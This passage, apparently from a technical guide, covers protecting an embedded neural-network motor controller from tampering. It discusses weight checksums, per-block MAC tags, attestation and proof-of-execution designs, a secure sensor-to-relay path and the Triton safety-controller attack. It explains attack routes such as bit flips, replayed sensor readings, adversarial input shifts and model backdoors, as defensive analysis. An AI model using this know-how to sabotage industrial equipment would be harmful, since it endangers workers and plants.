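| HASHTAG, a hash of the network compared at run time | 100% | 0.01% | 1.8 kB |

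These rates depend on the attacks that the developers tried. A two-bit checksum has only four possible values, so many alterations produce the correct one. Velčický and colleagues add that an attacker who can also flip the checksum defeats RADAR with one more fault, so the checksums must be stored in memory that the attacker can't reach. There is little reason to accept anything weaker than a full digest on a motor controller that can spare 79 milliseconds a minute.

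The timing of the checks deserves some thought. If they come exactly on the minute, hostile code can alter a weight just after one and restore it just before the next. Random times make this risky. If the checks come at random, once every T on average, an alteration that lasts for a time t escapes with probability

e^(−t/T)

With T at one minute, a ten-second alteration goes undetected 85% of the time, and a five-minute one 0.7% of the time. This is adequate for the motor controller, where sabotage has to last for hours or days, but not for an electronic lock.

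Hostile code must also be unable to run during the check. If switching off interrupts for 79 milliseconds is too long, the device can hash the model in pieces, with a digest for each. But hostile code could then run between pieces, restoring the weights not yet checked and altering those already checked. Checking the pieces in random order makes this harder.

### A tag on every block

A digest only gives an answer once the device has read the whole model. To check weights as they arrive from memory, the chip can store a short authentication tag with each block. Like the HMAC tokens in CASU, a tag depends on a secret key:

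tag = MAC(K, address ‖ version ‖ data)

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed function, used here to compute a tag from each weight block's data, address and version. Including the address stops an attacker from swapping two genuine blocks, and including the version stops them from restoring a block from an older model. With a 64-bit tag, a blind guess succeeds once in about 18 billion billion attempts.

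The storage depends on the size of the blocks. With 8-byte tags, it comes to:

| Block size | Tags for 78 kB | Tags for 1 GB | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 9.8 kB | 125 MB | 12.5% |
| 512 bytes | 1.2 kB | 15.6 MB | 1.6% |
| 4,096 bytes | 160 bytes | 2 MB | 0.2% |

General-purpose processors tend to use 64-byte blocks because they fetch memory in pieces of about that size. A neural accelerator reads weights in long runs, so it can use larger blocks. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) matches its tags to the accelerator's 512-byte transfers. A block much larger than a transfer would force the accelerator to fetch data it doesn't need yet to check the tag.

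The chip checks tags on every read, so it can catch a Rowhammer flip or a corrupted DRAM block before the network uses it, but not a fault that occurs inside the accelerator after the check.

### Why weights can do without a hash tree

Tags alone are not enough for memory that the device keeps rewriting. Suppose the motor controller stores its learned corrections in external memory and updates them every night. Each update gets a new version number, and the device has to store the latest number for each block. If it stores those numbers in the same external memory, an attacker can copy a block with its tag and version number in March and put all three back in June. The three still match each other, so the controller accepts the corrections from March.

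A hash tree prevents an attacker from passing off old data as current. The chip combines the version numbers of, say, eight blocks into one hash, eight of those hashes into another, and so on up to a single root that it keeps on the chip. Every write changes the root, so old data no longer match it. The drawback is that a read may have to fetch and check a value at every level of the tree. A 1 GB memory has 15.6 million 64-byte blocks, so a tree with eight branches at each point needs eight levels. Caching recently checked values avoids many of these checks.

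Weights are simpler to protect because nothing writes to them between updates. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses this to do without the integrity tree. The accelerator keeps one version number for the whole model in an on-chip register and increases it whenever it loads a new model. An attacker can't change the register, and an old block of weights fails verification because its tag contains the old number.

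Intermediate results do change, but in a fixed order. MgX builds their version numbers from the input's index and the layer's index, which the accelerator already tracks. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the version numbers would not repeat for 2^56 inputs.

In simulations of an open-source accelerator, Hua and colleagues found that MgX slowed networks by less than 1%, while general-purpose protection with a tree slowed them by 20% to 30%. Both figures include encryption and integrity protection. GuardNN's later prototype on a reconfigurable chip ran up to 3.1% slower, but it only encrypted the data, so that figure doesn't include any slowdown from tags.

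This suggests that Tessera's proposed tree is unnecessary, at least for weights. However, if the register holding the version number returned to zero at every restart while the key stayed the same, tags from before the restart would become valid again. GuardNN avoids this by generating a new memory key for each session. A device that keeps its key could instead use the release number from the signed manifest as the version number, as long as no two releases share one.

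### Proving that a flip does no harm

All this protection would be cheaper if it only had to cover the weights that matter. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, built a tool called BFAVerifier that looks for them before the model ships. It works on one parameter and one input at a time:

1. The tool replaces the parameter with the range of values that bit flips could give it.
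2. It computes limits on the network's outputs over that whole range.
3. If the correct answer still wins everywhere within those limits, no such flip can change the result.
4. If the limits are too loose to decide, the tool can pass the question to an exact but slower solver.

The researchers applied the quick part of the method to networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 8,000 to 6 million parameters. For 8-bit networks, with one bit flipped and the picture unchanged, they proved 99.03% of the sampled parameters safe. With up to four bits flipped in the parameter and small changes to the picture, they proved about 95% safe. Analysing the 8-bit networks took 14.8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 488 hours for testing each possible flip separately.

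These proofs give stronger assurance than tests with random bit flips, but they cover less than the percentages suggest. In a network of 77,700 parameters, the remaining 0.97% would be about 750 parameters, and an attacker needs only one that works. Each proof also applies only to one picture and small changes to it. Most importantly for the motor controller, the tested networks stored biases with as few bits as weights, so the results don't carry over to LiteRT's 32-bit biases.

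Zhang and colleagues suggest protecting only the parameters that the tool can't show to be safe, and acknowledge that attackers could use it to choose their targets. Selective protection saves little on a microcontroller, because hashing the whole model is already practical. It is more useful on a larger chip, for deciding which layers to check most often.

### Reporting to an outside verifier

So far the device has judged itself. With remote attestation, an outside party, such as a server at the factory, can judge it too. The server sends a random number, called a challenge, and protected code on the device answers with

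report = HMAC(K, challenge ‖ memory)

The server knows the key and what the memory should contain, so it can compute the expected value and compare it with the one the device reports. Each check uses a new challenge, so hostile code cannot resend an old report. Hostile code can still block the report, so the operator should treat a missing report as a failed one.

A correct report shows that the memory held the right bytes when the device computed the report. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) stresses that the report shows nothing about the memory's contents at any other time. Proving that the device used those bytes to produce a particular score requires a different kind of evidence.

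Suppose an attacker alters a weight in a motor controller's flash at 10:00 and restores it at 11:00. If the server requests a report at noon, the report will correctly show the original weight, even though the controller ran with the wrong one for an hour.

*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (2020) closes this gap with RATA, a small circuit that monitors program memory for writes. One of its two designs reads the time from a clock at each write and stores it where software can't change it. The attestation report includes that time, so the server would learn, for example, that a write occurred at 11:00 on Wednesday, two days after the last authorised update.

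Small devices rarely have a clock that an attacker can't tamper with, so the other design uses the server's challenges to date a write. After a write, the device stores the next challenge it receives. The server has a record of when it sent each challenge, so it can place the write between the previous report and the one at noon. This is less precise than a timestamp but enough to raise the alarm.

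RATA also makes most reports faster. If the record shows no write since the last full check, the device can hash the short record instead of the memory, which takes the same time however large the model is. The paper includes formal proofs of both designs and reports that their overhead is acceptable even on cheap devices.

The shortcut works only if every change is a write that the circuit can observe. A physical fault that flips a stored bit leaves no record, so the server should still request a full hash periodically. RATA's record also covers only program memory. If the controller copies its weights to SRAM and computes from the copy, an attacker can alter and restore that copy without RATA recording the change.

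### After the alarm

When a check fails, the device should discard the score it was computing. That may be the only suspect score if the device uses tags. If it instead checks a digest once a minute, every score since the last successful check is suspect, and the device may have to re-examine readings it classified as normal.

The next step is to reload the model from its stored copy, which faults in working memory do not affect, and check the reloaded model. This would take roughly a tenth of a second on the motor controller, a delay that a motor can easily tolerate.

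Reloading must have a limit. If hostile code changes the weights again one second after every check, a controller that checks once a minute and simply reloads will run with altered weights 98% of the time. The device should count failed checks in a place that hostile code can't reset, and switch to a fallback after a few failures.

The right fallback depends on what happens when the device stops:

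| Device | Danger of stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor motor | Lost production | Cut the power |
| Coolant pump | Other equipment overheats | Keep running on a fixed vibration limit and call an engineer |
| Infusion pump | The patient misses medicine | Keep to the rate a nurse last set and sound an alarm |
| Robot arm | It drops what it is holding | Brake and hold the position |
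| Drone | It falls | Land with controls that do not use the network |

The maker has to choose and test the fallback in advance, and protect its code as well as the check itself. Otherwise, an attacker may find it easier to trigger the fallback than to alter the weights usefully. If the controller cuts the power after a single flipped bit, an attacker who only wants to halt a production line needs to flip just one, which is another reason to try a reload first.

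A device should also log the bit flips it corrects. An error-correcting code can fix flips without interrupting the device's work, but a sudden rise in corrections may mean that someone is mounting a Rowhammer attack or that the chip is failing.

A device that detects tampering may also need to alert others. *Beyond Histotrust* (Pereira, Paulin and Hennebert, 2026) connects a tampering detector on an embedded neural network to a blockchain, which passes the alert to neighbouring machines. The paper compares the time needed for detection and alert with the time a bit-flip attack needs to affect the network's decisions, and any of these checks should be judged the same way. The blockchain makes sense where the machines belong to companies that don't trust one another, but signed messages would serve the same purpose in a single factory. In either case, the neighbours should respond to an alert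 by checking their own weights rather than stopping, because otherwise one flipped bit could shut down the whole line.

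## Thresholds and the path from sensor to actuator

Protecting the weights does not protect the network's input data or its output score. Suppose the motor controller's 78 kB network and its limit of 77 are in permanently locked flash, but an attacker has taken over the application through a bug in its communication software and wants to keep a failing motor running.

### Ways around an intact threshold

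| What the hostile code does | Why the motor keeps running | What else needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces the sensor readings with a recording from a healthy day | The network correctly gives the recording a low score | The sensor's interface, its buffer and any DMA channel that fills it |
| Changes the working copy of the preprocessing constants | A dangerous reading reaches the network scaled down to a normal one | The preprocessing code and its memory |
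| Overwrites the score | The comparison uses the attacker's number | The memory that holds the results |
| Skips the comparison | Nothing ever reads the threshold | The comparison code and whatever starts it |
| Drives the output pin | The relay stays closed regardless of the score | The pin's registers |

Replaying old readings is probably the hardest of these to notice, because the scores look like a healthy motor's and even vary a little.

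Protecting only part of the path achieves little. If the maker moves the network into the secure world but leaves the application in control of the relay's pin, hostile code can ignore the score. It makes sense to secure the relay first and work back towards the sensor.

### Building the path back from the relay

On a chip with TrustZone-M, the secure world can take over the relay's pin if the chip allows that pin to be configured as secure. The secure world must also control the register that selects which circuit drives the pin. Otherwise, hostile code could connect the pin to a non-secure timer and hold the relay closed.

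The comparison also moves into the secure world and reads the limit directly from locked flash each time. The network can run there too, or in a separate compartment like VECODI's, as long as its score goes directly to the secure world and not to the application.

In VECODI, the protected inference program contains the sensor driver, so it can read the input and run the network without interruption, which prevents other software from replacing the readings in between. Kiri and colleagues tested this with images from a camera interface. The protection again added less than a millisecond to a full cycle of about 1.4 seconds.

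The driver must also set up the sensor before each reading, because hostile code may have changed its settings. Many vibration sensors have an adjustable range. Switching one from ±2 g to ±16 g typically makes every reading an eighth of its proper size, so a failing bearing looks healthy.

Finally, the application must not be able to decide whether any of this happens. VECODI does not cover denial of service, so hostile code could defeat it here by never asking for a score. A complete cycle for the motor controller would go as follows:

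1. A timer that only the secure world can set interrupts the application once a second.
2. The secure world sets up the sensor, reads it and prepares the readings.
3. It runs the network and compares the score with the limit.
4. If the score is no higher than 77, it sends one pulse to a watchdog, a timer circuit outside the microcontroller.
5. The watchdog keeps the relay closed for three seconds after each pulse. If no new pulse arrives, the relay opens and the motor stops.

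The relay should need current to stay closed, so that a power failure also stops the motor. The watchdog should respond only to a change in the signal, since a pin stuck at one level would otherwise keep the motor running. The pulse must come from the code that has just made the comparison, because a pulse from a general timer routine shows only that the timer still works.

Under this arrangement, hostile code can easily stop the motor by crashing the chip. That is tolerable for a conveyor but not for a coolant pump.

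Microcontrollers without TrustZone-M would need extra hardware. *GAROTA* (2021) describes a circuit that guarantees a trusted function runs whenever a chosen event occurs, even if an attacker controls the rest of the software. The event can come from a timer, an input pin or the network. In one example, the function sounds an alarm when a temperature or carbon dioxide reading passes a limit. According to *ACFA* (2023), a later design that builds on this idea, neither malware nor a compromised DMA controller can tamper with the function while it runs.

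Running the network in the secure world can also disrupt the application's clock. Many small devices use a real-time operating system, which keeps time by counting regular interrupts. *Resolving Conflicts Between RTOS Timekeeping and Uninterruptable Trusted Computing* (2026) points out that secure services often block these interrupts and that earlier work largely overlooked the effect. If the interrupts come every millisecond, the network runs for 20 milliseconds once a second, and the chip records only one missed interrupt, the clock loses 19 milliseconds every second, or about 27 minutes a day. The design in *Provable Execution in Real-Time Embedded Systems* avoids blocking interrupts by letting an unmodified operating system interrupt the protected computation, and it uses the secure world to detect interference.

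### How much code the path has to trust

The threshold comparison and the actuator pulse take perhaps a dozen lines of code, and a simple sensor driver takes a few hundred. The inference library accounts for most of the roughly 35,000 lines that Kiri and colleagues counted when everything was in the secure world.

VECODI's much smaller count applies to a different guarantee, that a bug in the inference code can't expose the secure world's keys. A guarantee that the motor stops when a bearing fails still requires the inference code to be in the trusted computing base, because a bug in it can produce a wrong score wherever it runs. Kiri and colleagues accept that they can't guarantee a correct result if that code has a vulnerability.

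A maker could reduce the amount of code by writing a routine for one specific network instead of using a general library. A small vibration network may need only a few kinds of operation, so its routine could be short enough for a person to check line by line. The maker would have to check the routine again whenever the network's structure changed.

### A limit that does not depend on the model

The motor controller's temperature limit doesn't need a network or software. One common type of temperature sensor has a resistance of 10,000 ohms at 25 °C and roughly 900 ohms at 90 °C. A comparator is a circuit that switches its output when one voltage passes another. One on the circuit board can compare this sensor with a fixed 900-ohm resistor and open a second relay, in series with the first, when the motor gets too hot. The fixed resistor sets the limit, so changing the limit requires soldering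 in a different resistor.

If the temperature sensor's wire breaks, its resistance becomes very high, which makes the motor appear very cold. A second comparator can treat an impossibly low temperature as a fault and stop the motor. Many microcontrollers have built-in comparators, but software usually controls their settings, so a separate comparator on the board is safer unless the chip can lock those settings.

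The comparator limits the damage if the network fails or an attacker gets past it, but it can't replace the network. A cracked bearing may change the vibration pattern long before the motor heats up, and only the network has a chance of detecting that change.

Factories with more complicated hazards use separate safety controllers. *TRISIS Malware* (2017), a report by the industrial security company Dragos, explains that these run independently of the ordinary controls and can stop a machine whatever those controls are doing. Their output circuits can switch to a safe state if the main processors fail or, in some cases, if the power fails.

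| | Protected path through the network | Comparator on the board | Separate safety controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Subtle patterns | One quantity past a fixed limit | Several quantities, combined by simple rules |
| What has to work correctly | The sensor, the chip, the secure world, the inference code and the model | A sensor, a few components and a relay | Its sensors, processors, firmware and program |
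| How an attacker could change the limit | A flaw in the secure world, or a stolen signing key | By altering the board | Through the workstation that programs it |

The comparator is cheap enough to add to the motor controller regardless of what else the maker does, but a separate safety controller would probably cost more than the motor controller itself.

### What a proof of execution shows

The protected path acts on the genuine score, but a server elsewhere in the factory can't tell that it did. Attestation shows only what the memory held, not whether the processor ran it. De Oliveira Nunes, Eldefrawy and colleagues (2020), in *APEX*, describe a circuit for small microcontrollers that closes this gap. It works with attestation code in ROM, as follows:

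1. The server sends a random challenge, the address of the program it wants the device to run, and the address where the output should go.
2. Ordinary software on the device stores these settings and starts the program.
3. When the processor reaches the program's first instruction, the circuit sets a one-bit flag, EXEC, to 1. No software can write to this flag.
4. The circuit clears the flag if an interrupt or a DMA transfer occurs during the run, or if the program stops before its last instruction. It also clears the flag if anything changes the program or the settings before the report is complete, or if anything except the program writes to the output.
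5. The ROM code computes a report and sends it to the server with the output.

The report is

report = HMAC(K′, program ‖ output ‖ settings ‖ EXEC)

where K′ is a key derived from the device's secret key and the challenge. The server knows the program it asked for, so it can compute the report that an undisturbed run would give, with EXEC equal to 1, and compare the two.

Including the challenge in the settings stops malware from running the program early and saving the result. Storing a new challenge clears the flag, and only a fresh run from the first instruction can set it again.

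*A Verified Architecture for Proofs of Execution on Remote Devices* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, describes a fire sensor built this way on an MSP430 microcontroller. Adapting the existing program took about 30 extra lines of C. Together with the attestation hardware, the circuit added 44 registers and 302 lookup tables to the processor, increases of about 6% and 16%. Computing a report took about 900 milliseconds for 8 kB of memory. At that rate, a program with 23 kB of weights would need about 2.6 seconds for each proof, plus the time to run the network. Any interrupt during the run would invalidate the proof.

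De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues say that the method can produce sensors that "cannot lie", but this holds only against software attacks. A valid proof shows that the right program read the right input pin, not that the sensor wired to that pin was still bolted to the motor. If someone moves the sensor to a healthy machine, the device will report a low score with a valid proof.

The program's other inputs can be false as well. The report covers the program, its output and the settings, but not everything that was in SRAM before the run. If the program reads its preprocessing constants from SRAM, hostile code can change them beforehand without clearing the flag. The constants should therefore be part of the program.

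The proof also does not rule out bugs. *Tiny-CFA* (2020) notes that APEX by default does not protect against attacks that use a bug to make a program run its own instructions in the wrong order. *Tiny-CFA* builds on APEX to report the path the program took.

A proof also can't force the device to act. If hostile software keeps the program from running, the server receives no valid report and can raise an alarm, but only a watchdog or a guaranteed function like *GAROTA*'s will stop the motor.

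### Triton and the key in the wrong position

In 2017, attackers used the Triton malware, also known as TRISIS and HatMan, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. The controllers, Schneider Electric's Triconex Tricon, were installed to shut the plant down safely in an emergency. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) dates the attacks to June and August 2017 and attributes them to a Russian state research institute.

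Each controller had a physical key switch. The controller accepted program changes when the switch was in the PROGRAM position and was supposed to reject them when it was in the RUN position. According to Dragos, the switch at the plant was in the PROGRAM position during normal operation. ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, a US government advisory, confirms that the malware could install itself only when the switch was in this position.

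The attackers had reached a computer on the safety network, and the protocol for programming the controllers required no authentication. Later analysis found that the malware used an inherent vulnerability in the product, contrary to Dragos's initial report. *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes how the malware used a previously unknown flaw to gain full privileges and add itself to the firmware in the controller's memory. The malware also altered a check that compared the firmware in memory with the stored copy.

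After that, the malware could read and write memory and run code even with the key switch set to RUN, so turning the key back would not have locked the attackers out. A full reset would have removed the changes, because they existed only in memory.

Dragos warned that such access could let an attacker change the set points that trigger the safety system, which is the same attack as raising the motor controller's limit to 127. It considered forcing a shutdown much easier than causing physical damage, which would take detailed knowledge of the plant. CISA thought it very likely that the attackers had a companion attack on the plant's ordinary controls, but no one had found one.

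The plant's shutdown revealed the attack. *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (CircleID, 2017) quotes the security firm FireEye's finding that program code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check. The FBI attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. MITRE records that the plant stopped for more than a week.

Redundancy caught this attack, but it would be unwise to rely on it against future attacks. Each Tricon has three processor modules that vote on every output, and the controller takes a module out of service if its output differs from the other two. This works well against a flipped bit in one module, but if all three run the same malicious program, their outputs will match and the vote won't detect it.

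The switch failed because people had a reason to leave it in the wrong position. Kfir, chief technology officer of the security vendor Radiflow, says operators often leave the key on PROGRAM so that engineers can make changes remotely. His explanation is plausible, though he has a commercial interest in the problem. ICS-CERT recommends never leaving controllers in that mode and showing operators an alarm when the key is in the wrong position. The alarm helps, but operators may pay less attention to it as they get used to it.

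A motor controller's maker can wire the service switch so that the unsafe position, in which the controller accepts changes, also disconnects the relay. The motor cannot run in that position, so operators will soon turn the switch back. This design would not suit a plant that has to keep running during program changes, as the Tricon allows plants to do.

The switch should also block writes electrically, for instance through the write-protect pin of an external flash chip. If the block depends on software reading the switch, hostile software can bypass it. An electrical block on the flash would not have kept Triton out of working memory, so the device still needs memory protection.

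Signed updates would not have been a sure defence either. Later Triconex models use certificates to authorise program changes, but CISA warns that the certificates are stored on the programming workstation, where an intruder could use them. The motor controller's signing key should not be stored on any computer that can connect to the controller.

### When an intact model is wrong

All the protections in this section could work perfectly and the motor could still fail, because the network can be wrong about genuine data. An attacker can look for such errors deliberately. Suppose a simple detector multiplies 256 readings, each between 0 and 1, by its weights and adds the results. If an attacker can shift every reading by a small amount ε in whichever direction lowers the sum, the sum falls by

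ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₂₅₆|)

With weights of average size 0.1, that is 25.6 × ε. A failing motor with a sum of 2.0 has a score of 0.88, well above the limit of 0.80, which corresponds to a sum of 1.39. To avoid the alarm, the attacker has to lower the sum by 0.61:

0.61 / 25.6 ≈ 0.024

A change of 2.4% of the range in each reading is enough, and it could be hard to distinguish from noise. Networks with several layers often have the same weakness, because many small changes can add up. Locking the weights doesn't hinder either method of attack, though producing the right changes is much harder by shaking the motor's housing than by sending signals down the sensor's wire.

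Write protection also preserves any backdoor planted before the developer signed the model. LATCH needs a physical fault to trigger its backdoor, but others respond to a pattern in the input, such as a short burst of vibration at one frequency. The developer has to guard against these before signing, by controlling where the training data come from and testing the finished model. The temperature comparator would still work, since a backdoor in the network can't affect it.

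The threshold itself may be wrong from the start. Suppose an engineer means to store the limit of 77 but types it into a field that expects hexadecimal. The device stores 0x77, which is 119, and in LiteRT's format the limit becomes

(119 + 128) / 256 ≈ 0.96

A failing bearing with a score of 0.90 no longer stops the motor. The maker can correct the limit with a signed update if it is stored in flash. If it is stored in OTP memory whose bits only go from 0 to 1, nobody can change 119 back to 77, because that requires clearing bits, and every controller from that production run will permanently have the wrong limit.

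A compromise is to keep the working limit in the signed image and store only a ceiling in OTP memory. With a ceiling of 0.90, the maker can adjust the limit as it learns more about the motors, but no update can raise it above that. This holds only if the code that enforces the ceiling is also permanent, since a thief with the signing key could otherwise install a program that ignores it. Someone could also mistype the ceiling, so the factory should test a finished controller on recordings of failing motors before it programs the permanent value into the other controllers.
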